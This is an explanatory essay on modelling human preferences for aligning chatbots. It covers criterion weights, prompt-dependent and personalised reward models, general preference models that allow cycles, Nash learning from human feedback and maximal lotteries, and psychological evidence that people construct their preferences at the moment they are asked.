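Later models still adjust poorly to the situation, even when given a description of it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same user request and the same preference stored in the model's memory, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

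In one pair of situations, the stored preference is that the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has enough credit for that coffee in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 picked the right answer in both situations when choosing from four prepared replies. When it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

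The models chose suitable prepared replies for both situations in 24% to 66% of pairs but wrote suitable answers for both in only 4% to 18%. In 71% to 92% of pairs, their written answers followed the preference in both situations. The figures were almost the same for pairs in which the model had chosen both prepared replies correctly, so failing to recognise the right answer can't be the whole explanation.

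Another language model graded the written answers strictly, counting even implicit reliance on the preference in the wrong situation as a failure. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one suggestion for each possible case. Still, the models usually gave a stored preference the same weight in every situation.

### Learning weights from comparisons

People often can't report their criterion weights accurately when asked. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* that rating, ranking and pairwise comparison can give different weights for the same person. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* that comparing two delivery routes is easier than saying exactly how much fuel should count against driving time.

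They therefore infer the weights from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. If Δᵢ is A's lead over B on criterion i, the probability of choosing A is a logistic function of w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ. This is ordinary logistic regression on the score differences. Here the weights don't have to add up to one, because their overall size shows how consistently the person chooses.

After each answer, the program changes each weight by η(1 − p)Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the chosen option's lead on criterion i, p is the probability the model had given that choice, and η sets the step size. For the same leads, a more surprising answer changes the weights more. If all three weights start at 1 and someone chooses reply A over B, when A leads by 2 on accuracy and trails by 1 on each of the other criteria, p is 50%. With η at 0.2, the weights become 1.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for the other two.

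Defresne and colleagues keep several estimates of the weights and favour questions about options that score well on average or on which the estimates disagree. On a computer-configuration task and a routing problem, their method needed fewer questions than earlier methods and found better solutions. It assumes that a person balances the criteria the same way for every route, so a driver who cares more about speed in an emergency would need a separate set of weights.

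Weights can be inferred from comparisons only through the differences between options, so the weights of overlapping criteria are hard to separate. If the more accurate reply in every pair is also longer by a proportionate amount, no number of comparisons is enough to determine whether people value accuracy or length. If a criterion is missing, its importance gets attributed to the recorded criteria that correlate with it. If those correlations differ between two situations, the weights can appear to change when they haven't.

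*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that a robot detect which features its training left unclear, then direct people's attention to them when it asks for comparisons. This partial remedy helps with features on the robot's list, but it can't reveal a criterion that nobody thought to include.

The list of criteria can also be too long. In *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue that people can't attend to every criterion, so their method searches for the smallest sets of criteria that explain a person's choices. For example, if someone prefers A to C, either accuracy or brevity alone could explain the choice. If they also prefer A to B, only a set that includes accuracy works, because B is better than A on both other criteria.

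A learner can also work with uncertain weights. Chen and colleagues represent each weight as a range and look for plans that suit the whole range. If the weight of warmth is between 0.1 and 0.3, A always beats C, because the choice changes only at one third. If the weight of accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.5, either A or B could be better, so the learner can ask about accuracy next.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

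A reward model can adjust its weights to the situation by using a gating network, a small neural network that takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each criterion. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an early version, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They first used eight datasets of ratings to train it to score replies on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then trained the gating network on pairwise comparisons to set the weights. They wanted safety to count heavily for prompts that invite a dangerous answer, but not for requests for help with a maths problem.

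ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two replies. A Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same language model scored 83.6. ArmoRM did much better on reasoning and difficult chat questions, but slightly worse on easy chat questions. The comparison doesn't show how much the changing weights helped, because ArmoRM also learned from the detailed ratings.

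Most of ArmoRM's criteria were also strongly correlated with verbosity, so non-negative weights would have favoured long replies whatever the prompt. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each criterion's score, choosing the multiple so that the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset. This reduces the bias towards length, but it could also penalise replies that are longer because they are more complete.

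The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so the model scores all replies to a prompt with the same weights and cannot represent cyclic preferences among them. Two people who type the same prompt also get the same weights. *PrefMoE* (2026) instead uses a gating network that takes the behaviour being scored as input. Its weights can differ between two options in the same comparison, but each option still gets a single score, so the model can't represent cycles either.

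*MiCRo*, the prompt-dependent mixture of Bradley-Terry models, learns from ordinary comparisons without ratings on named criteria. The researchers then adjusted the network that sets the mixture's proportions, using 50 examples per criterion that describe what the user wants. They compared MiCRo with a single reward model and with a mixture with fixed proportions. The table shows the average accuracy on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings on five criteria, and on nine types of criterion from RPR.

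| Test data | Single reward model | Fixed mixture | *MiCRo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement on RPR came from having several reward functions, and letting their proportions change added about four points. The advantage was smaller when the models were trained on a much larger general dataset and then tested on RPR, with *MiCRo* reaching 81.1% and the single model 80.0%. Few public datasets record users' wishes, so the researchers had to add descriptions of them to HelpSteer2 themselves.

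Unlike ArmoRM, which averages scores, *MiCRo* averages choice probabilities, so this kind of model can predict a cycle for a single prompt. Suppose three equally weighted reward functions give A, B and C the totals in the table at the start of this section. Averaging the scores gives every reply a total of 2, so they tie. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probabilities makes A beat C, C beat B and B beat A, each 51% of the time. If the scores are five times as large, each figure rises to 65%. The cycle represents uncertainty about which ranking applies.

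### Weights for each person

The situation includes who is choosing, so another approach is to learn separate weights for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) does this and learns the criteria as well. The training data shows which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is. From these comparisons, the model learns a set of features that everyone shares and each person's weight on each feature. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which again requires just a logistic regression.

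Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a reply, such as its length and number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

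Learning new weights for the features of an ordinary reward model didn't help either. That model was trained without information about which comparisons came from the same person, so its features seem not to capture what people disagreed about. Developers may therefore need to track annotators from the beginning, because they can't easily recover individual preferences from a pooled model later.

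The evidence about real people is indirect, because Barreto and colleagues' second test used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. They kept only the comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary data, since they selected the most contested comparisons.

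They also prove a bound on how well such models generalise to new users. Collecting more answers from the same people can't remove all of the error, but adding more people can. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. However, one answer per person isn't enough to tell whether anyone's own preferences form a cycle, because that takes at least three answers from the same person.

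Many personalised reward models include the user's past comparisons in the prompt instead of using explicit weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models use the user's choices. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. The models kept 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap.

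The models made some use of the examples. In one case, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. The researchers suggest that the models rely on clues such as the user's earlier questions, without learning which replies the user liked. To address this, they update some of the network's internal parameters after each example, adding a term for the chosen reply and subtracting one for the rejected reply, so that swapping the labels reverses the update. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best existing methods.

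*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that choices alone don't give this kind of model enough information to adapt to new weights, and that response times can provide the missing information. A faster answer suggests a clearer preference between the options. Barreto and colleagues' results show that choices alone can be enough for a method that learns the weights directly, so the limitation may apply mainly to models that must infer everything from the prompt.

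### Trade-offs that no weighted sum can express

Even with perfect criteria and a known situation, a weighted sum can't represent every sensible preference. Suppose reply P scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, R scores 1 and 9, and Q scores 4 on both. Someone who wants a reply that is acceptable on both criteria would choose Q. But no weights that sum to 1 can put Q first, because its total is always 4, while the totals of P and R add up to 10, so at least one of them gets 5 or more.

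None of the three replies is worse than another on both criteria, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. Q lies on a concave part of the frontier, where it bends inwards, and maximising a weighted sum never selects such points. Choosing between P and R at random would give an average of 5 on each criterion, which is better than Q. Chen and colleagues describe a rescue robot that can reach some compromises between distance and fire risk only by randomising between routes. Randomising may be acceptable over many trips, but a user who asks one question gets either P or R, not the average.

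Changing the scale of the scores can solve the problem. If the model adds the logarithms of the scores with equal weights, it ranks replies by the product of their scores. Q then wins with 16, compared with 9 for both P and R.

Rescaling each criterion isn't always enough, because the importance of one can depend on the level of another. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study evaluations in which people score several criteria and give an overall rating. They prove that for some preferences, the best weighted sum predicts the overall rating as badly as guessing, up to a constant factor, even if the model rescales each criterion and includes interactions between criteria.

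Their own method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. It fits a flexible function, penalises departures from a weighted sum, and sets the size of the penalty using held-out data. If a weighted sum is accurate, the method performs almost as well as ordinary linear regression.

On 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews, this reduced the prediction error by 12% compared with a weighted sum. Most of the remaining error was disagreement between reviewers who had given the same criterion scores, which no function of those scores could predict. The method eliminated 69% of the error that a better function could remove. Kitch and Shah also fitted separate functions for business, family and couples' trips, and the prediction error fell by about 8% in each case. A weighted sum therefore predicted ratings reasonably well, but was a poorer description of what travellers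 valued.

They found a clearer departure from a weighted sum in 75,859 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4. Raising one of these scores by a point increased the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other scores were low, and by about 1.2 when they were high. The most flexible version of the method predicted the ratings best and the weighted sum worst.

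A weighted sum could still rank the papers correctly despite this. Reviewers might add up the criteria and then use the rating scale unevenly, so that the same improvement raises a strong paper's rating more than a weak one's without changing the order given by the sum. For a learner that uses only comparisons, the important change is in the trade-off between two criteria. For example, if one criterion matters more when both scores are low and the other matters more when both are high, no fixed weights will give the right order. Even a rule like this can't produce a cycle as long as each option has one total in each situation.

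## Learning pairwise preferences directly and treating alignment as a game

Criterion weights explain a preference cycle by recovering the situation behind each choice, but a learner can also leave the cycle unexplained. In that approach, it estimates P(A over B) for every pair of replies without assuming a ranking, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats in most comparisons.

The method works the same way whether a cycle comes from one person's regret, a divided group or a forgotten purpose. It still assumes that P(A over B) and P(B over A) add up to 1, and that both depend only on the prompt and the two replies, not on their order or on what the annotator read earlier.

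### Giving each reply a vector

The most direct pairwise model is a language model that reads a prompt and two replies together and predicts which reply people will prefer. But its prediction can change with the order of the replies, and comparing every pair takes far more computation than scoring each reply once. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general preference model that avoids both problems.

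Their language model reads each reply once and turns it into a short list of numbers, or vector. In the smallest version, reply A becomes (a₁, a₂) and reply B becomes (b₁, b₂). The log-odds that people choose A over B are then

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and the logistic function turns s into a probability, as in Bradley-Terry. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. In matrix form, s(A, B) is the dot product of RA and B, where R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and rotates a vector by a quarter turn. R is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign.

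An ordinary reward model is the special case where the second number is 1 for every reply, so s(A, B) is a₁ − b₁, the difference between the two replies' scores.

Cycles become possible when both numbers vary. For vectors of length 1, s(A, B) is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so A beats any reply that lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Suppose the three chatbot replies are 120 degrees apart:

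| Reply | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

Then s(A, B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, and s(B, C) and s(C, A) are the same. The logistic function of 0.866 is 0.70, so each reply beats the next 70% of the time. Rescaling the scores is enough to make the cycle stronger. Zhang and colleagues include a multiplier that depends on the prompt, and later work with the same model divides the scores by 0.1 during training, which would raise 70% to more than 99.9%.

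No fourth reply D with a vector in the same plane can beat all three replies. The vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so s(D, A) + s(D, B) + s(D, C) is also zero, and the three terms can't all be positive. The same is true of uneven cycles, because D beats only the replies in the half-circle ahead of it, and the replies in a cycle can't all fit in one half-circle.

This is a serious limitation, because three flawed replies might form a cycle while a fourth is better than all of them. Using four numbers per reply solves it. The model then adds up the contributions of two pairs. For example, A, B and C can each get the extra pair (1, 0), while D is (0, 0) followed by (0, −1). The extra pair is the same for A, B and C, so their cycle doesn't change, but D has log-odds of 1 against each of them and wins 73% of the time.

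Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among n replies if it uses 2n numbers for each reply. In their experiments, they used between two and eight numbers per reply, so the model could not fit every possible pattern.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues argue that a model should not have to discover the ranking through rotations. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each reply an ordinary score r as well as a vector:

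s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The cyclic part is the general preference model's formula. Because the vectors have length 1, it has a maximum size for each prompt, so a reply with a high enough score beats every member of any cycle.

They also present a theorem that the general preference model cannot guarantee this. They say that for any fixed number of dimensions, the model cannot represent some cycle together with a reply that beats all its members. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance and shows only that no further vector can then beat them all. With different vectors, such as the four-number arrangement above, the model can represent a cycle of any length together with a reply that beats every member. The hybrid is also a general preference model, with one extra pair of numbers, (r, 1). Its advantage is practical, because the model doesn't have to learn how to encode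 the ranking during training.

The hybrid is based on the fact that any set of pairwise log-odds splits in exactly one way into a difference of scores and a remainder that averages to zero for every reply. Each reply's score is its average log-odds against all the replies, with its log-odds against itself counted as zero.

Suppose s(A, B) = 2, s(B, C) = 1 and s(C, A) = 0, so that people choose A over B 88% of the time, choose B over C 73% of the time, and split evenly between C and A. The scores are

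- A: (0 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 2/3
- B: (−2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = −1/3
- C: (0 − 1 + 0) / 3 = −1/3

Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The remainder is a cycle of strength 1, although the preferences contain no strict cycle because A and C tie. A cyclic part can appear even when the ranking is consistent. If people instead preferred A to C with log-odds of 1, they would rank A, B and C in that order, yet the cyclic part would still be 2/3. The cyclic part is always a third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop, and Bradley-Terry requires that sum to be zero. A nonzero cyclic part therefore shows that Bradley-Terry gets the strengths of the preferences wrong. The preferences form a cycle only if the cyclic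 part is larger than every score difference that opposes it.

A trained hybrid also does not cleanly separate the ranking part from the cyclic part. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the replies' vectors average to zero. In one of their models, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is large for vectors of length 1. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ranking, so its size in a trained model is a poor measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

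### From maximising a score to playing a game

A learner that models pairs directly has no highest score to aim for, so it needs another definition of a good chatbot. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. Each player chooses a policy without seeing the other's choice. Each policy then generates a reply, and the players' payoffs are the probabilities that a randomly chosen person prefers their reply. For policies π and π′, the first player's payoff is

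P(π over π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y over y′), summed over all pairs of replies y and y′

The goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival. Because both players have the same options, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every rival. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier researchers called the same policy the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner.

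The game counts how often a reply wins and ignores the margin. Munos and colleagues point out that this can conflict with maximising a reward even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Suppose one chatbot always gives a reply that scores 0, while another gives a reply that scores 20 a tenth of the time and one that scores −1 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 1.1, but the first wins about 66% of comparisons. If a chatbot could produce any reply at will, always giving the best one would satisfy both objectives.

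### Staying close to the starting model

As in ordinary RLHF, developers add a penalty for moving away from a starting policy μ:

P(π over π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

The first player loses τ times its own distance from μ and gains τ times its rival's distance, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. Ye and colleagues give a practical reason for the penalty. A learned preference model is accurate only for replies like those in its training data, so a policy that moves far from μ can find replies that the model wrongly rates as excellent. The equilibrium policy is unbeatable only under the learned model, and people may still prefer another policy's replies.

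Ye and colleagues also propose a more cautious method, which assumes the least favourable preference model that still fits the data. Its guarantee requires data that cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and any other policy. They consider this requirement unrealistic for language models because different models' replies vary so much.

At the regularised equilibrium, each reply's probability is its original probability times exp(w/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where w is the reply's win rate against the equilibrium policy. Ordinary RLHF uses the same formula with a fixed score in place of w. Win rates change with the policy, so if the chatbot gives one reply too often, the win rates of the replies that beat it rise. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics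 in which players choose better options more often but not always.

### Finding the equilibrium step by step

Training a chatbot against its latest version might seem sufficient, but in a cyclic game the policies can chase each other in circles. The average of all the policies may still approach the equilibrium, but using that average would mean storing many large language models. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the latest policy converge instead. Each round has three steps:

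- Mix the current policy with the starting policy, by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) and rescaling. The step size is η.
- Find each reply's win rate against this mixture.
- Multiply each reply's probability in the mixture by exp(η × win rate) and rescale again.

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. The starting policy gives each reply a third of the time, and the current policy gives A half the time and the others a quarter each. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, one round looks like this:

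| Reply | Current policy | Mixture | Win rate against mixture | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 39% | 23% |
| C | 25% | 26% | 61% | 29% |

C gains most because it beats the overused reply A. As C becomes more common, B will gain in turn. The pull towards the starting policy damps these swings.

If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves this bound, but reducing the penalty τ tenfold makes it a hundred times larger. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study a different algorithm that needs no penalty. After an initial period, its error shrinks by a constant factor each round if some equilibrium gives every reply a positive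 probability. This condition fails whenever one reply beats all the others.

These guarantees apply to explicit tables of probabilities. For a real language model, Munos and colleagues generate one reply from the current policy and another from an approximation of the mixture, then use the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward. In their tests on summarising text, mixing a modest share of the starting policy into the opponent worked better than pure self-play or training only against the starting policy. They do not claim to have shown that the method beats RLHF.

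### How the self-play methods differ

Later methods mostly vary the opponent and the way they measure a win.

| Method | Opponent | What raises a reply's probability |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | A fixed policy | Its win rate |
| Nash-MD | A mixture of the current and starting policies | Its win rate |
| SPPO | The current policy | Its win rate |
| GPO | The current policy | Its average log-odds |
| DSPPO | The current policy | Its win rate, under a preference model that changes during training |

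Training against a fixed opponent is simple but doesn't generally lead to the equilibrium. If the opponent mostly gives A, the best response is to give C every time, and a new opponent could then beat that policy by giving B.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) trains a chatbot in rounds. In Huang and colleagues' version, the chatbot writes five replies to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each reply would beat the others. Training then changes the logarithm of each reply's probability by about η × (win rate − ½). If η is 1, a reply that wins 70% of the time becomes about 22% more likely before rescaling.

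Zhang and colleagues propose general preference optimisation (GPO), which replaces the win rate with its log-odds. Raising a win rate from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but more than doubles the log-odds. Near-certain wins therefore count for much more, which makes the game somewhat different and changes its equilibrium.

Dynamic self-play preference optimisation (DSPPO) uses the hybrid model, starting with only its ranking and gradually adding the cyclic part. In round t, Huang and colleagues multiply the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29% of its full weight in the second and 42% in the third. Their main experiments stop after three rounds, so the chatbot never trains on the full preference model. Their convergence proof applies to a much longer run.

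*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an extension from two players to several and applies self-play to image generators.

### The equilibrium as a voting rule

Voting theorists had already studied the game without a penalty. Its solution is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn, who also developed skew-symmetric bilinear utility, proposed them independently in 1984. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback produces a maximal lottery, as long as people who are indifferent choose at random.

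The voting game's payoff is the margin, the share of people who prefer the first option minus the share who prefer the second. This equals 2P − 1, where P is the payoff in Munos and colleagues' game. Doubling every payoff and subtracting 1 doesn't change which strategy is best, so the two games have the same solution.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Their average margins are:

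- against a player who always chooses rock, p − s
- against a player who always chooses paper, s − r
- against a player who always chooses scissors, r − p

A maximal lottery can't have a negative margin against any of them, so p ≥ s, s ≥ r and r ≥ p. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, so each is one third.

If the majorities in a three-way cycle are unequal, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier group where 45% judge by accuracy, 30% by brevity and 25% by warmth, B beats A by 10 points, A beats C by 50 and C beats B by 40. The lottery therefore gives A a probability of 40%, B 50% and C 10%.

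*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two conditions, one about merging groups of voters and one about adding similar options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the proof from fractions of a population to electorates with a finite number of voters.

### When the equilibrium mixes replies

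*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if no two replies are tied, the equilibrium mixes replies exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues had stated the corresponding result for maximal lotteries.

If one reply, W, beats every other reply, any policy that sometimes gives something else will lose to a policy that always gives W, so the equilibrium must always give W. If no reply beats all the others, a policy that always gives the same reply will lose to a policy that always gives a reply that beats it. The equilibrium must then be a mixture of replies.

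Preferences can contain a cycle without the equilibrium mixing replies. In one of the paper's examples, three replies form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium gives the fourth reply every time.

More generally, the equilibrium uses only replies from the top set, the smallest group in which every member beats every reply outside it, but it may not use all of them. In the paper's example, the top set has four replies, and the equilibrium uses three of them a third of the time each and never uses the fourth. The fourth beats one of the three with two thirds of the vote but loses to the other two by the same margin, so it wins only 44% of the time against the mixture.

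These results assume that the KL penalty is negligible. With a substantial penalty, both Nash learning and ordinary RLHF still produce varied replies, because the penalty keeps them close to a starting model that does.

### Does randomising serve minorities?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on 2,048 simulated choices between red, green and blue. The simulated people belonged to three equally large groups whose rankings formed a Condorcet cycle. Self-play produced a chatbot that named each colour about a third of the time. RLHF produced one that always named green. Nothing in the groups' preferences favoured green over the other colours, so small accidents of training had decided the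 answer.

Munos and colleagues add that mixtures can be less sensitive to changes in the population. In their example with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, a tiny change in the proportions makes the RLHF policy switch completely from one reply to another, while the equilibrium mixture hardly changes.

But a maximal lottery does not give each group a share that matches its size, as the example with unequal groups shows. In that example, ordinary RLHF without a penalty would always give A, which has the highest average win rate. A third rule, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite reply.

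| | Always A | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 100% | 40% | 45% |
| Probability of B | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Probability of C | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| People who get their first choice | 45% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| People who get their last choice | 25% | 35.5% | 32.3% |

The maximal lottery gives C only 10% of the time, although a quarter of people like C best. Compared with always answering A, it gives fewer people their first choice and more people their last. But it protects against a rival. A chatbot that always gave B would win 55% of the vote against one that always gave A, but would only tie with the lottery.

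The people who judge by warmth do benefit from the lottery. It gives them A, their least favourite reply, only 40% of the time instead of every time. But the lottery mixes replies only while majority preferences form a cycle, however large or unhappy the minority is. With 49% judging by accuracy, 28% by brevity and 23% by warmth, it gives A 44% of the time. If the accuracy group grows to 51%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it every time. A KL penalty would smooth this jump, but the minority would still lose most of its influence.

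The paper's proof that mixing is almost certain with many replies also gives little reason to think mixing protects minorities, because it relies on small panels whose cycles are mostly sampling noise. In that case, the mixture consists of replies that the wider population finds about equally good, so it adds harmless variety but protects no particular group.

Brandl and colleagues argue that people accept lotteries more readily when a decision recurs often and the stakes are low. They suggest using maximal lotteries to choose where co-workers have lunch or which song a radio station plays next, but expect a lottery for the US presidency to be highly controversial. In their simulations, maximal lotteries spread probability over fewer than four options on average, even when 30 were available.

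A chatbot fits the first description from the developer's side, because it may answer the same question thousands of times. But an individual user may ask only once, and someone who asks twice may get conflicting answers. Conflicting answers hardly matter when the question is about a favourite colour, but they could be dangerous when it is about a medicine. Annotators who can check the facts will usually agree on medical questions, so the equilibrium would be a single answer. The risk is greater where annotators disagree because most of them can't tell which reply is right.

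Randomising is also a poor substitute for finding out what someone wants. If the chatbot could identify which criterion each person cared about, it could give everyone in the table their first choice. Otherwise, it could still set out the alternatives or ask about the user's purpose. If a majority preferred such a reply to each of A, B and C, it would be the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium would always select it.

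## The view that preferences are formed when people are asked

General preference models don't require preferences to fit a single ranking, but they still assume that people have a preference between two options before anyone asks. Many psychologists doubt this and argue that people often form a preference only when they have to answer, so how the question is asked helps determine the answer.

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks that preferences, like the third umpire's pitches, often don't exist until people are asked for them, at least when the choice is important, complicated or unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes and surgery.

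This view is testable. If people looked up a stored ranking, two equivalent ways of asking would produce the same order. Psychologists call this consistency procedure invariance, and people's answers often violate it.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In a study published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
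|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Each gambler chose one of the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% of the time they put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked for more money for the long shot. Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal.

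One explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, but pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose. In a later experiment, replacing cash prizes with things like restaurant dinners and cinema passes cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%, presumably because those prizes are harder to price.

A preference reversal can look like a cycle. Suppose a gambler chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. If each bet is worth exactly its price to the gambler, the preferences form a cycle, because the gambler prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as 12 chips, prefers 12 chips to 8, and values 8 chips the same as the safer bet. But the prices could be wrong. The gambler might take 10 chips instead of the long shot,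 despite having priced it at 12.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by also offering people a sum of money between their two prices, 10 chips in this example. Someone who chooses the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over 10 chips, and 10 chips over the safer bet has made cyclic choices. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. In the other 90%, people's prices were inconsistent with their choices, mostly because they had overpriced the long shot.

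Most preference reversals are therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences. People can have one consistent ranking when they choose and a different one when they set prices. A reward model could fit all their choices perfectly, and developers would never learn that another question would have produced a different ranking.

The two rankings can differ greatly. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

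Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals by paying people more and explaining the task better, but the reversals persisted. Slovic reports that markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency did eventually eliminate them. This suggests that people can learn to be consistent, but not that they had a consistent ranking to begin with.

### Failing to notice a swapped choice

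*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when they are credited with the opposite of their choice, as one might expect if their preferences were firm. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's RLHF data. After half of the choices, a new page displayed the reply they had picked and asked them to justify it, except that on four of these trials per person it displayed the other reply.

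Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none of their four. When the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, one person picked a reply about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The reply swapped in for it described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had previously found it in choices between photographs of faces and in political opinions.

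The 91% figure overstates how readily people abandoned their judgments. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people reported nothing wrong but gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen. Their reasons fitted the swapped reply in only 21%. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to fit either reply in particular.

The study also doesn't show whether people would make the same choice again, because Wu did not ask them to repeat any comparisons. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, but those labels came from other people, so someone with stable but unusual preferences would also disagree with them. The study doesn't test transitivity either. That would require comparisons among at least three replies to the same prompt, and even someone with a perfectly consistent ranking could miss a swap.

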